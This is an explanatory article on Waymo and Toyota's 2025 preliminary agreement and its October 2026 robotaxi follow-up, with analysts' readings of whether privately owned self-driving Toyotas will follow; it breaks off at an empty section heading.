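# Waymo and Toyota's 2025 plan for privately owned self-driving cars

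## What the companies announced in April 2025

On April 29, 2025 (April 30 in Japan), the self-driving company Waymo and the carmaker Toyota announced a preliminary agreement to explore working together. Part of the plan concerned robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers and belong to a managed fleet. The companies would also study how to use Waymo's technology in privately owned cars, which they call personally owned vehicles (POVs). This was a departure for Waymo, whose business is fleets. In October 2026, the companies announced a fleet of Toyota robotaxis that will start in Japan in 2027. On private cars, Toyota (2026) wrote only that the partners would "continue to explore".

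### The parties

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. It began in 2009 as the Google Self-Driving Car Project. Its first cars were Toyota Prius hybrids, which the engineers aimed to have drive themselves over ten uninterrupted 100-mile routes, according to Waymo's company history. Waymo makes the Waymo Driver, a system of sensors, computer and software, and has always needed other companies to build the cars that carry it. At the time of the Toyota announcement, its ride-hailing service, Waymo One, was providing more than 250,000 trips a week in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin. By September 2026 the service had reached 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Its backers have valued Waymo at $126 billion, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*.

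Toyota, the world's largest carmaker, sells a safety and driver-assistance package called Toyota Safety Sense in cars around the world. Its software subsidiary, Woven by Toyota, has worked on automated driving and runs Woven City, Toyota's experimental town in Japan. Before the Waymo announcement, Toyota had backed the Chinese developer Pony.ai, the American robotaxi startup May Mobility and the trucking firm Aurora, according to Automotive News' *Toyota and Waymo tie-up could reshape the self-driving tech landscape* (2025).

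### Who is driving, and who owns the car

Much of the confusion about the Toyota agreement comes from the loose term "self-driving". Engineers use a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, which the standards body SAE International maintains. Three of these levels are relevant to the agreement.

At Level 2, or driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and stays responsible for the driving. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the scale, gives the rule of thumb that anyone who is supposed to be paying attention is still driving, however much the car helps.

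From Level 3 upward, the system performs the complete driving task, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether a person must be ready to take over. A person in a Level 3 car may stop watching the road but has to take over when the system requests it. Within set places and conditions, a Level 4 system has to cope even if the person does not respond, according to the wording reproduced in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*. An owner could sleep in a Level 4 car within those limits, but sleeping in a Level 2 car would be dangerous at any time.

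Whether a car is privately owned is separate from how much of the driving it automates. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 cars, which means they drive without a human driver, but only within a service area the company has mapped and tested. A fleet operator decides where each car goes, services it at a depot and can take it off the road the same day if something looks wrong, while a private owner takes the car home and drives it to places the developer has never mapped. Either kind of car could in principle have a Level 4 system or one that only assists a human driver, so a Toyota sold with Waymo technology might drive its owner to work by itself or just have better lane-keeping.

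### The joint statement, clause by clause

Waymo published the announcement on its blog, and Toyota (2025) published the same text in its newsroom, adding short descriptions of the two firms. The companies said they had "reached a preliminary agreement to explore a collaboration" on developing and deploying autonomous driving technologies. They had agreed only to explore working together, and later in the text they called the arrangement a "potential collaboration" and a "potential partnership". CleanTechnica (2025) reported that a spokesperson said more details would follow if the companies reached a definitive agreement. It also cited the news site TechCrunch's observation that the language was vague.

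The companies "aim to combine their respective strengths to develop a new autonomous vehicle platform". In the car industry, a platform usually means the common base on which a maker builds several models, but the companies did not define the word or describe the vehicle. CleanTechnica thought the platform was meant for a robotaxi service and that Toyota might later build it into other cars. That seems the most likely reading, because the sentence on private cars that follows begins "In parallel".

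In parallel, the companies said they "will explore how to leverage" Waymo's technology and Toyota's vehicle expertise to "enhance next-generation personally owned vehicles". "Enhance" is a modest term that could cover either a driverless system or smoother automatic braking. They also said the scope of the collaboration would keep evolving through discussions, so the private-car work could grow or be dropped.

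A later passage is more specific about what might go into those cars. After a few lines praising Toyota Safety Sense, the companies wrote that they aim to speed up the development and adoption of "driver assistance and automated driving technologies for POVs". On the SAE scale, driver assistance leaves a human driving, while automated driving starts at Level 3. Toyota could satisfy the first half of that phrase by selling an improved Safety Sense that includes some Waymo software but still needs a human to watch the road throughout. The phrase makes automated driving an aim too, but it doesn't promise a driverless private car, and Level 3 would meet that aim as well as Level 4.

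The mention of driver assistance was a surprise coming from Waymo. Automotive News recalled that early in the project, Waymo's engineers became alarmed when people fell asleep behind the wheel while the system drove. Those incidents were a major reason for the decision to build only systems that leave no role for a human. Toyota's researchers also worried about mixing people and machines, but their Guardian system kept the human in charge of the driving at all times and stepped in only in an emergency. Both companies had therefore been wary of systems in which a machine drives and a person supervises, but the April 2025 wording makes such systems a possibility again.

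In the statement, the companies describe Woven by Toyota as Toyota's "strategic enabler", contributing "advanced software and mobility innovation", but give it no specific task. In its own release, *Driving the Future of Autonomous Mobility Forward* (2025), the subsidiary says it expects to play a "key enabling role" and cites its experience in adapting new technology to mass production. Presumably, it would help adapt Waymo's equipment so that Toyota's factories can install it and Toyota's engineers can approve it. The subsidiary also wrote that the venture was "still in its preliminary stages".

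The announcement mentions using Toyota vehicles in Waymo's ride-hailing fleet only once, in a quotation from Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive. Mawakana spoke of exploring the partnership, adding Toyota's cars to "our ride-hailing fleet" and offering Waymo's technology to people who buy Toyotas. The announcement doesn't specify a number of cars or a city. Hiroki Nakajima, the Toyota executive vice president also quoted, spoke of a zero-accident society and of reaching more people around the world, but didn't mention robotaxis or private cars.

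In the firmest sentence of the announcement, the companies wrote that Waymo "will now begin to incorporate aspects of its technology for personally owned vehicles". This is a commitment to start work, without the qualifier "explore". Yet Waymo was to do this work "through this strategic partnership", which the opening paragraph had described as only potential. "Aspects" could mean the whole Waymo Driver minus a few sensors or just a piece of perception software, and the companies did not specify what Waymo would incorporate them into. George (2025), in *Toyota And Google's Waymo May Build An Autonomous Car Platform Together*, reported that on the day of the announcement Waymo's spokesperson, Chris Bonelli, talked of exploring how the technology might enhance Toyota's cars. A Waymo spokesperson could give George no specifics. The companies' sentence suggests that Waymo had decided to spend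 some engineering time on private cars, but it is poor evidence of a product.

The companies also cited Waymo's safety record of 81% fewer injury-causing crashes than a human benchmark in the places where it operates. That figure comes from Level 4 fleet cars, so it does not necessarily apply to a car with different sensors or one that relies on its owner to watch the road.

The statement contains no launch date, model or price. The Decoder's *Waymo and Toyota begin exploring self-driving tech for personal vehicles* also noted the lack of a timeline. The companies did not specify a level of automation for the private cars. They disclosed no investment or licence fee, so it is impossible to tell who would pay whom. They also did not say who would be responsible for a crash. That question hardly arises at Level 2, where the human stays responsible, but no one could sell a Level 4 car without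 settling it.

The announcement also did not say whether the partnership was exclusive. Bonelli told George that Waymo's existing plans with Hyundai and with Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, remained in place because the company wanted "multiple vehicle manufacturing partners". But Bonelli was talking about the robotaxi service. It remained unclear whether another carmaker could also license the technology for private cars, or whether Toyota had asked for a head start.

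### Pichai's remark on April 24

Five days before the announcement, Alphabet held its quarterly call with investors. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore, asked whether Alphabet had decided, or needed to decide soon, if Waymo's long-term business would be licensing its technology or running its own ride-sharing and delivery service. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said this was probably the first question about Waymo on any of these calls.

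In the transcript of Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), Pichai did not commit to one business model. He said the aim was to build "the world's best driver", which would leave several models open in different parts of the world. Alphabet "can't possibly do it all" itself, he said, and he listed its partners: Uber, whose app offered Waymo rides in Austin and would soon do so in Atlanta; Moove, which was to manage fleets in Phoenix and Miami; and carmakers. He mentioned private cars in one sentence: "There are future optionality around personal ownership as well." He ended by saying Waymo was "widely exploring" while staying focused on safety and on scaling up.

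"Optionality" is an investor's word for keeping a possibility open. Pichai's remark did not commit Alphabet to anything, and he did not mention Toyota. But he very probably had the Toyota talks in mind, because the companies announced their preliminary agreement five days later, and two companies of this size do not negotiate one that quickly.

Financial losses may be one reason for leaving the licensing route open. On the same call, Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, reported that Other Bets, the division that includes Waymo, had lost $1.2 billion in the quarter on revenue of $450 million, and said that Waymo was working towards "a sustainable business model". By the third quarter of 2026, the division's quarterly loss had grown to $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million, Hong reported. Other Bets also includes other ventures, so these figures are only a rough guide to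 the robotaxi business. Still, a carmaker that paid for the technology and sold the cars to its own customers would bring Waymo money without requiring it to buy and run another fleet.

### The Fiat Chrysler talks of 2018

The idea of selling Waymo's technology to private buyers dates back to at least May 31, 2018, when Waymo and Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) announced that they were "beginning discussions" about using Waymo's system, perhaps under licence, in a vehicle "available to retail customers". In the same release, *FCA US LLC Expands Partnership With Waymo* (2018), now hosted by FCA's successor, Stellantis, they announced that FCA would supply up to 62,000 more Chrysler Pacifica Hybrid minivans for Waymo's driverless fleet. Waymo had not previously disclosed such talks with any carmaker, according to Korosec (2018), in *Waymo Has Ordered Way Mo’ Self-Driving Chrysler Minivans*.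 Waymo told Korosec that the talks were at an early stage and that any licence would be non-exclusive.

Two years later, in July 2020, the partners went further, and on paper further than Waymo and Toyota did in 2025. FCA made Waymo its exclusive partner for Level 4 technology, and Waymo committed to deploying that technology across FCA's "full product portfolio", according to Stellantis' *FCA and Waymo Further Expand Autonomous Driving Technology Partnership* (2020). The first vehicle was to be a delivery van, the Ram ProMaster, but Waymo (2020) also listed "personal car ownership" among the uses it was working towards, and its chief executive at the time, John Krafcik, spoke of "personal-use vehicles around the world".

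No such car went on sale. EVMagz's *Stellantis and Waymo Deepen Partnership, Eyeing Autonomous Ram Delivery Vans* reports that Waymo took only a fraction of the 62,000 minivans, and that little more was heard of the delivery van until Carlos Tavares, then head of Stellantis, talked of reviving it. In April 2023 Waymo confirmed that it was replacing all its Pacificas with electric Jaguars (Hope, 2023, *Waymo's Robotaxis Go All-Electric, Testing Expands to Austin*).

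The failed FCA precedent should not count for too much, because the technology Toyota might license is far more proven than the one FCA was discussing. When the FCA talks began, Waymo had received 600 minivans and had not yet opened its ride-hailing service to the public. When it signed with Toyota, it was selling a quarter of a million rides a week. But the FCA case does show that a public announcement of this kind does little to bind the companies, even when its terms are firmer than Toyota's. Stellantis has since turned to another developer, the British company Wayve. Stellantis (2026) announced in June 2026 that the two would explore Level 4 robotaxis with Uber under a non-binding memorandum. They already had an agreement on "L2++", the industry's term for more capable driver assistance that a human must still supervise.

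## How analysts read the agreement

The companies had published few terms, which left analysts plenty of room for interpretation. They saw the agreement as a new route to driverless private cars, a sensible partnership for a distant goal, Waymo's search for income, and another of Toyota's bets on self-driving firms. These explanations overlap, and Augustin Wegscheider, who co-leads Boston Consulting Group's Center for Mobility Innovation, supported three of them in one article. The trade press mostly quoted financial analysts, consultants and investors, who said more about money than about safety.

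### A new route to driverless private cars

Analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley were among the most enthusiastic. They told investors that the largest carmaker, the largest robotaxi firm and the largest search company together made "a formidable combination", Automotive News reported. Investing.com's article on the note, *Toyota/Waymo deal brings legit competition for Tesla, Morgan Stanley says* (2025), gives their reasons and reports that they called the news a "major milestone".

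One reason was the need for driving data. The newest driving systems use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and language and produce driving actions, and training them requires a great deal of real driving. Morgan Stanley called the contest a "race for photons", in which the company with the most cameras on the most roads collects the most visual data. Tesla had about 8 million cars on the road whose functions it could change through software. At about that time Waymo was operating some 700 robotaxis, according to WardsAuto. Adding the cars of even a small share of Toyota's customers would multiply Waymo's number many times over.

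The companies' statement doesn't mention sharing data, however. Waymo also couldn't learn anything from Toyota's cars until Toyota had sold some with suitable sensors, so the data would come only after the companies had succeeded with private cars and would do little to help them produce the first one.

Morgan Stanley's other reason, that Waymo does not sell cars, is more persuasive. A carmaker that licensed Tesla's software would be paying a direct competitor. The analysts thought this difference might attract more carmakers to Waymo over time and push Tesla to license its own system or find partners.

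Brian Nowak, also of Morgan Stanley, told WardsAuto that this was Waymo's "first partnership and licensing" of its technology for private cars. He saw a chance for Waymo to supply the "autonomous mode software" for a broader range of vehicles in both the near and long term. The Japan Times also called the partnership Waymo's first step from ride-hailing into personal vehicles. Both overlooked Waymo's 2020 agreement with Fiat Chrysler. Nowak's word "licensing" was also premature, because Toyota and Waymo had not announced a licence. WardsAuto also went beyond the evidence when it reported that Sundar Pichai was considering personal Waymos "through the Toyota partnership", because Pichai had not mentioned the partnership.

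Wegscheider made a more modest claim, telling Automotive News that there was "a clear business case" for carmakers to invest in personally owned autonomous vehicles. General Motors had apparently come to a similar view by December 2024, when it gave up its Cruise robotaxi service and turned to automation for private cars. CBT News' *Waymo moves beyond fleets with Toyota self-driving car partnership* presents this change as part of the same industry trend.

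If Morgan Stanley was right about the new route, Toyota should eventually name a Level 4 model for private buyers and a year for its launch. No other explanation of the agreement requires such an announcement. Other carmakers should also agree to put Waymo's technology in the cars they sell to the public.

### The comparison with Tesla

Much of the press treated the agreement as a challenge to Tesla. Electrek's *Waymo and Toyota partner to go after Tesla with personal self-driving vehicles*, by editor-in-chief Fred Lambert, made the boldest version of this case. Lambert wrote that Waymo was well ahead in robotaxis, while Tesla planned to start in Austin that June with 10 to 20 vehicles. But many people still saw Tesla as the leader in personally owned self-driving cars. Tesla used the same technology in its customers' cars as it planned to use in Austin, and it had built the sensors neatly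 into the bodywork, which matters more to a buyer than to a taxi passenger.

Lambert expected Waymo to develop hardware that would fit Toyota's consumer cars. That would answer the argument of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that Waymo's vehicles cost too much to compete. Lambert noted that Musk had been talking for more than a year about licensing Tesla's software to other carmakers, without disclosing any progress. Waymo now seemed to be doing what Musk had promised, though Lambert conceded that it was early.

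Tesla's troubles made the comparison more attractive. WardsAuto quoted Ross Gerber, an investment manager, who was "disturbed by the lack of progress and the overpromising on robotaxis". His complaint is about Tesla and does not depend on the agreement between Toyota and Waymo.

The terms only partly supported the comparison. Lambert wrote that the collaboration would focus on private cars, but Waymo and Toyota had listed a new vehicle platform first, with private cars "in parallel". They had not mentioned Tesla or a hardware set.

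The comparison with Tesla works best for driver assistance. Tesla was already selling a system that a human had to supervise, and Toyota and Waymo had named driver assistance among their aims, so a Toyota with Waymo-built assistance would compete with an existing Tesla product. Neither side had a Level 4 product for private buyers. Tesla had promised owners unsupervised driving but had not delivered it, while Toyota and Waymo had made no such promise. Tesla did have millions of cars on the road that it hoped to upgrade.

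### A distant goal and a reason to partner

Wegscheider saw a business case for driverless private cars, but in the same Automotive News article he described the industry's efforts to put Level 4 technology in them as still distant. For that reason, he said, "it makes sense for automakers to partner versus building in house." A carmaker that develops its own system has to pay engineers for years before it sells anything, and may then find that it chose the wrong design. Waymo is already paying to develop such a system because its robotaxis need one.

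Toyota had particular reasons to want help. The Japan Times reported that the company was trying to catch up with the systems of Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD, and that Woven by Toyota had suffered delays after a management overhaul in 2023. Toyota had also said in 2024 that it and the telecoms company NTT would jointly invest ¥500 billion ($3.3 billion) in driving software that uses AI to predict and respond to accidents. Woven by Toyota gave its own explanation for the Waymo agreement, writing that progress in AI and sensing was widening what cars could do and that it believed the industry needed to collaborate.

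Automotive Dive called the agreement the latest example of an established carmaker turning to a technology partner. Nissan had announced a partnership with Wayve earlier that April, and Suzuki was working with the Japanese start-up Tier IV, according to The Japan Times.

Several writers gave reasons to expect a long wait. Li (2025), in *Waymo, Toyota looking at self-driving tech in cars that you'd buy*, noted that many questions about accidents and liability were still open, and that driverless cars could operate in only some places. The Japan Times thought regulation would be a particular obstacle in Japan, where it expected cars to need human supervision for the time being. The investor Steve Greenfield, in *Toyota and Waymo collaboration signals shift toward mass-market AV adoption*, thought Waymo might start fitting its equipment to Toyotas fairly soon, but put a driverless car for consumers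 in the "longer term". Greenfield called that car Level 5, which means it could drive itself anywhere. Waymo's cars cannot do this, and Toyota would wait much longer for one that could than for a Level 4 car.

If this view is right, the companies would have kept describing the private-car work as exploration for years, without giving a date or showing a prototype. A long silence about both is weak evidence for the view, because the companies would sound much the same if they had quietly lost interest. By April 2026, people in the market had spent a year wondering what the announcement meant, according to *Will Tokyo Be Waymo’s First Toyota Market?*, an issue of The Road to Autonomy's newsletter on the self-driving industry.

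### Income for Waymo

Robotaxis are expensive to run, and Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, told Automotive News that "no one has figured out a business model yet that works for this". Abuelsamid thought Waymo's managers probably felt they had to find a way to cover their costs. Licensing the technology to Toyota might lower operating costs. Automotive News Europe reported that experts similarly thought the robotaxi business alone could not justify the investment.

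The losses at Alphabet's Other Bets division, which have grown since, are consistent with Abuelsamid's argument. But Waymo's backers value it so highly that it can probably afford to wait for its fleets to become profitable. WardsAuto cited a projection that the robotaxi market would grow from $400 million in 2023 to nearly $46 billion in 2030. Such projections are often badly wrong, but an executive who believed this one would be in less of a hurry to sell software to Toyota.

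Abuelsamid also thought Toyota and Waymo could develop an advanced driver-assistance system sooner than a driverless car, to compete with those from Mobileye, a large supplier to carmakers. Waymo had long objected to systems that share the driving with a human, but he thought it had "maybe stepped away from the dogma". Buyers might pay for a car that let them take a road trip without having to watch the road.

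That example goes beyond driver assistance, because a car whose owner is allowed to stop watching the road is at least Level 3. Toyota would probably take longer to offer that than to add Waymo software to a Level 2 system.

Morgan Stanley also expected the agreement to affect Mobileye. The bank's analysts noted that the driver-assistance market was getting crowded and that Chinese carmakers were including more high-end features as standard. This would make it harder for Waymo to support itself on licence fees. If cars in China include hands-free motorway driving as standard, Toyota can't charge much extra for it there, and Waymo can't charge Toyota much either.

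If Abuelsamid was right, a Toyota with Waymo technology in which a human is still responsible for at least part of the driving should go on sale before any driverless private car, and Waymo should start to receive licence fees. A year later, The Road to Autonomy described a similar possibility. It wrote that if the partnership grew to include private cars, the companies could disrupt the market for "L2+", a more capable form of supervised driving, and compete with Tesla in "a direct showdown".

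### One of Toyota's several bets

Toyota had been backing outside self-driving firms for years, including Pony.ai, May Mobility and Aurora. Wegscheider thought it smart for carmakers to back several such firms at once, especially across different regions.

In February 2020 Toyota led a funding round in which Pony.ai raised $400 million, the biggest single investment in a Chinese self-driving company, according to TechNode (2020). At the time, Daimler, BMW and Volvo were delaying their own autonomous cars because they were unsure about regulation and profits. Two months earlier Toyota had led a $50 million round for May Mobility, which runs shared driverless transport (May Mobility, 2019). May Mobility has since used Toyota's Sienna minivan in commercial service. When it announced a later round of $111 million, it said it was also starting work on the e-Palette, a boxy Toyota shuttle.

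Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund had also invested a combined $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit, and Toyota promised up to $300 million more over three years to help cover the cost of preparing the vehicles for mass production, according to the Toyota Research Institute. Meanwhile, Toyota was developing its own fully autonomous system, Chauffeur, which it planned to test in Tokyo during the 2020 Olympics, Just Auto reported.

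Compared with this record, the Waymo agreement seems to have required little of Toyota. Toyota disclosed no investment in Waymo and did not give up its other partners. In February 2026 Pony.ai and Toyota began mass production of a robotaxi version of the bZ4X, Toyota's electric SUV. *Pony.ai and Toyota start mass production of bZ4X robotaxi in China* (Vimal, 2026) reported that they planned to build more than 1,000 that year. The two companies have worked together since 2019 and have a joint venture to design and make robotaxis, according to a company announcement carried by the news agency AAP. Eight months after production began, Toyota chose the same model for Waymo's fleet. Toyota would have less reason to build the same car for two developers if it expected only one to win.

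The four outside companies that Toyota had backed were all working on taxis, shuttles or trucks. Anyone who judged the Waymo agreement by that record would have expected robotaxis first and might have doubted that a private car would follow. The Road to Autonomy took this view in 2025, treating Toyota as a robotaxi manufacturer when it asked whether Waymo's partnership with Hyundai was "simply a placeholder" until a Toyota deal came through. Li also guessed that the new platform might be a custom-built robotaxi. Toyota's history of hedging explains why it would sign, but not why Waymo offered to work on private cars.

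### Where the readings part

The analysts disagreed most clearly about timing. Nowak saw a near-term opportunity for Waymo's software, though he meant commercial vehicles as well as private ones, while Wegscheider thought Level 4 private cars were a long way off. If Toyota announced that it would release such a car in the next two or three years, Wegscheider would have been too cautious.

The analysts also differed on how much of Waymo's system a buyer would get. Lambert expected a complete hardware set. Abuelsamid thought Waymo might sell something less than a driverless system. Toyota could put that on sale sooner, but Waymo would have to accept a car that shares the driving with a person, an approach it had rejected.

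Analysts also disagreed about which company needed the agreement more. If Waymo needs the income, it has a reason to keep pressing for private cars even when Toyota is slow. If Toyota was mainly hedging, it can let the work on private cars lapse and still have robotaxi businesses with Waymo and Pony.ai.

Greenfield and Li both expected Toyota robotaxis before driverless private Toyotas, and Morgan Stanley's and Wegscheider's arguments are compatible with that order. The robotaxi fleet planned for 2027 therefore fits the hedging explanation but is only weak evidence against the others. A Waymo-equipped Toyota on sale to the public would be much stronger evidence, and the first thing to check would be whether its owner still had to watch the road.

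## What the companies have done since

Waymo's robotaxi service roughly doubled in the year after the agreement, from 250,000 rides a week in April 2025 to about half a million in March 2026, when it had about 3,000 cars. In February 2026, when it was already giving more than 400,000 rides a week, Waymo raised $16 billion, partly to start in more than 20 further cities that year, including London and Tokyo, Hong reported. Private cars came up again in March, when one of Waymo's two chief executives appeared on a podcast.

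### Dolgov's remarks in March 2026

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, discussed the future of self-driving cars with Stripe co-founder John Collison on Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. Collison expected driver-assistance systems to keep improving until they converged with robotaxis. Dolgov disagreed about that route, because he regards assistance and full autonomy as different engineering problems, but he also expected the products to converge. People can take a ride through the Waymo app today, he said, and "Eventually, that'll be on your personal car." He seems to have meant the driverless system, which would be more ambitious than the driver assistance that Waymo and Toyota had listed among their aims in April 2025.

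A minute later Collison asked when he could buy a Waymo and keep it in his garage, so that he would never have to wait for one. Dolgov wouldn't give a date. He joked that Collison was not the first person to make this "product request" and that he would "add it to the list". Little can be concluded from the joke, but Waymo had promised eleven months earlier that it would "now begin" to incorporate its technology for private cars, and Dolgov didn't mention that work or Toyota.

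Dolgov said more about who might need such a car. Collison asked whether Waymo would one day serve every American address that gets mail, or whether somewhere like Ketchikan, Alaska, would never be worth the trouble. Dolgov had no doubt that Waymo's technology would get there eventually, but he was less sure which kind of service would make commercial sense. A robotaxi earns money only while it carries someone. Where trips are few, Waymo would do better to send the car elsewhere, and anyone who called one would then face a very long wait. Dolgov thought a privately owned car with the Waymo Driver was "maybe" how the technology would reach such places. The owner would bear the cost of leaving the car idle, as car owners do now.

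Figures from California suggest that he is right about the economics. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the state had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second quarter (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Hubbard thought Waymo might have added cars faster than customers, or sent some cars to prepare new territory. Either way, if Waymo drives this many empty miles around Los Angeles and San Francisco, it would presumably do worse in a small Alaskan town.

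But Waymo would first have to add such places to its service area, and it has little commercial reason to map and test the ones with the fewest trips. Dolgov said, though, that he thinks less about individual cities than about conditions such as snow, fog and freeways. If the Waymo Driver can handle a type of road and weather wherever they occur, opening a remote area should become cheaper. He said cold weather is one of the harder cases because it requires changes to the hardware as well as the software.

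Dolgov's argument also implies a smaller role for private cars than Morgan Stanley's analysts did in 2025, when they imagined Toyota's customers in general supplying Waymo with data. He was talking about places that robotaxis cannot serve profitably. In cities, he looked forward to reclaiming the land that parked cars take up, and a Waymo parked in its owner's garage would do little to free that land.

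### Growth and losses in the summer and autumn

In July, Sundar Pichai told investors that Waymo had opened its newest vehicle, the Ojai, to public riders (Pichai 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). His short update on Waymo, part of his prepared remarks, didn't mention Toyota or private cars. The omission is weak evidence of a loss of interest, since his April 2025 remark about personal ownership came in answer to an analyst's question.

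Growth was less steady by then, at least in California. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, and Hubbard calculated that it averaged around 288,000 rides a week in the state in July and August. In September its California rides reached a record of about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier and over 40% more than the entire service had provided each week in April 2025.

The extra rides have not brought Other Bets, the Alphabet division that houses Waymo, closer to profit. By Hong's figures, the division's third-quarter revenue rose only 8% from a year earlier, while its operating loss grew by over 40%. Waymo was still able to take out its first loan in October, borrowing $5 billion that it said it would spend on expanding the ride-hailing service.

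### The announcement of October 30, 2026

Eighteen months after the preliminary agreement, Toyota and Waymo announced "the next phase" of their collaboration. In 2027 they will begin testing a fleet of driverless bZ4Xs in Japan. Toyota already sells this electric SUV to the public, under the name bZ in the United States. In the following years, the partners plan to take the robotaxi version to the United Kingdom and other places that Waymo serves. They may be starting in Japan partly because people there and in Britain drive on the left, so a car built for Toyota's home market would suit both countries.

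Toyota will build the cars at its Takaoka plant in Toyota City, where workers will both assemble the base vehicle and fit Waymo's self-driving hardware. The robotaxi version will have generous rear legroom, automatic doors, a powered liftgate and ambient lighting. The partners chose these features for passengers in the back seat rather than for a driver.

In the release's only sentence about private cars, the companies wrote that they "will continue to explore the future of autonomous driving technology" for personally owned Toyotas. Neither executive quoted in the release mentioned them. Dolgov said that Waymo was up to 20 times safer than human drivers on serious crash injuries, a figure that comes from the robotaxi fleet. Hiroki Nakajima, the Toyota executive vice president, had spoken in April 2025 of reaching more people around the world. He now said he expected to reach them through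 Waymo's ride-hailing service.

The companies did not give the number of cars, the price Waymo will pay for them or the city where they will run. They had not yet chosen a location and would consider service areas and operating conditions in the coming months, according to News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027*, which draws on a Japanese television report. Herger (2026), in *Waymo and Toyota Announce Robotaxi Partnership*, wrote that the first cars would run in Tokyo, a reasonable guess given Waymo's plans for the city.

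It is also unclear when the first passengers will ride in a Toyota. News On Japan reported that the taxi service would start in 2027, but the companies promised only "initial operations to test and validate" the fleet that year, which they could do without carrying paying customers.

Most of the coverage was about robotaxis. *Waymo's Next Driverless Taxi Is A Factory-Built Toyota bZ* (Pappas, 2026) stressed that the car would come out of the factory ready-made. The car site Autoblog's 2025 headline was about a partnership to bring robotaxi technology to personal cars. Its October 2026 story, *Waymo Is Turning Toyota's Electric SUV Into A Driverless Robotaxi* (Furlong, 2026), described the whole plan as one "to work together on autonomous robotaxis". That description fits the new announcement well, but in their April 2025 statement the companies gave more space to private cars than to robotaxis.

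### How the plan changed between the two announcements

The robotaxi work has advanced most. In April 2025 it was only a brief comment from Mawakana about adding Toyota's vehicles to Waymo's fleet. By October 2026 the partners had chosen a model, a factory and a starting year.

The companies now promise less about private cars than they did in 2025. That year they named both driver assistance and automated driving as aims, and Waymo committed to starting work. In their October 2026 release, which was about taxis, they repeated neither that commitment nor the reference to driver assistance. They may have had no room for details, and Waymo's engineers may still be working on private cars. But the companies reported no results from eighteen months of exploring.

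Woven by Toyota's role, or at least the description of it, has also changed. In 2025 it was the "strategic enabler" of the collaboration, and adapting Waymo's equipment for Toyota's factories seemed the obvious job for it. In October the companies instead gave it the job of helping them explore how Waymo's data and experience could make roads safer for other road users, and no part in the work at Takaoka.

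The Japanese version of the release, Toyota's *トヨタ自動車とWaymo、安全な交通社会とすべての人の移動の自由に向け、自動運転分野における協業を拡大* (2026), ties Woven more closely to private cars. Directly after the sentence on cars for sale to the public, the companies describe the road-safety work as a step towards "this kind of future collaboration". The English version does not make this link. If the Japanese wording is deliberate, Woven's safety research could be groundwork for a private car, but this is a single phrase and does not commit the companies to anything.

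None of the main statements about private cars since April 2025 includes a date for one:

| Date | Who made the statement | What they said about private cars | Timeline for a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 24, 2025 | Sundar Pichai, Alphabet | Personal ownership is a future option | None |
| April 29, 2025 | Waymo and Toyota | They will explore using Waymo's technology; Waymo will "now begin" to incorporate aspects of it | None |
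| April 29, 2025 | Chris Bonelli, Waymo | Waymo is exploring how its technology might enhance Toyota's cars | None |
| March 2026 | Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo, on Cheeky Pint | Waymo's technology will be on "your personal car" and may suit places with few trips | "Eventually"; he declined to give a date |
| October 30, 2026 | Toyota and Waymo | They "will continue to explore" the technology for private Toyotas | None |

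### Whether the bZ4X is the "new platform"

In April 2025 the companies put a "new autonomous vehicle platform" ahead of everything else they hoped to develop. They did not use the phrase in October 2026 and didn't say whether the bZ4X had replaced that platform.

The answer depends on what Waymo and Toyota meant by "platform". Writers on robotaxis often use the word for any model that carries a developer's system. Herger lists the bZ4X in this sense, alongside Waymo's three other vehicle platforms: the Jaguar I-Pace, the Hyundai Ioniq 5 and Zeekr's Ojai. A bZ4X with Waymo's hardware and automatic doors is certainly a new platform of that kind. It also fits CleanTechnica's 2025 view that the platform would be a robotaxi first.

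Toyota was selling the bZ4X before its agreement with Waymo, so the car is not a new platform in the carmaker's sense of a shared base. The Ojai is much closer to a new design. Dolgov described it on Cheeky Pint as a car planned around the passenger, with sliding doors and a flat floor.

The platform probably became the adapted bZ4X. The partners wanted a Toyota that could carry the Waymo Driver, and modifying an existing car is quicker and cheaper than designing one. They could still be developing something more original, but it would be odd for them to have left it out of an announcement about the next phase of their work.

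### How factory fitting could help a private car

The companies have not linked the production line at Takaoka to private cars. The line could plausibly benefit a future buyer, but that is an inference.

Collison called Waymo's Jaguars a "retrofit", meaning that Waymo adds its equipment to a car designed for ordinary drivers. That is tolerable for a fleet of about 3,000, but it would be a poor way to make cars for the public, because every car would need a second round of work after leaving the production line, and Toyota would have to take responsibility for a vehicle that another company had altered. Workers at a single plant can install the cables and sensors before they close up the bodywork, then check the complete car. Toyota will learn how long this takes, what it costs and which parts cause problems, all of which it would need to know before it could offer the same equipment to private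 buyers.

Toyota already sells the bZ4X to the public, so its engineers could reuse some of the work of connecting Waymo's computer to the brakes and steering if they ever put the system in a consumer version. Dolgov said in March that the Waymo Driver adapts well to different vehicles and sensor arrangements, so a private car might not need exactly the same hardware as the taxi.

Toyota would still have to redesign much of the vehicle. An owner would want a proper driver's seat for roads where the system does not work, and might not want a car that looks like a taxi. A factory line also does not show that Toyota intends to build a car for private owners. It may only want to build a taxi, as it does with Pony.ai.

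## What a privately owned version would need

Before Toyota and Waymo could sell an automated car to the public, they would have to decide whether its owner may stop watching the road. That decision affects what the car costs, where it is useful and who is responsible for a crash.

### Assistance or full autonomy

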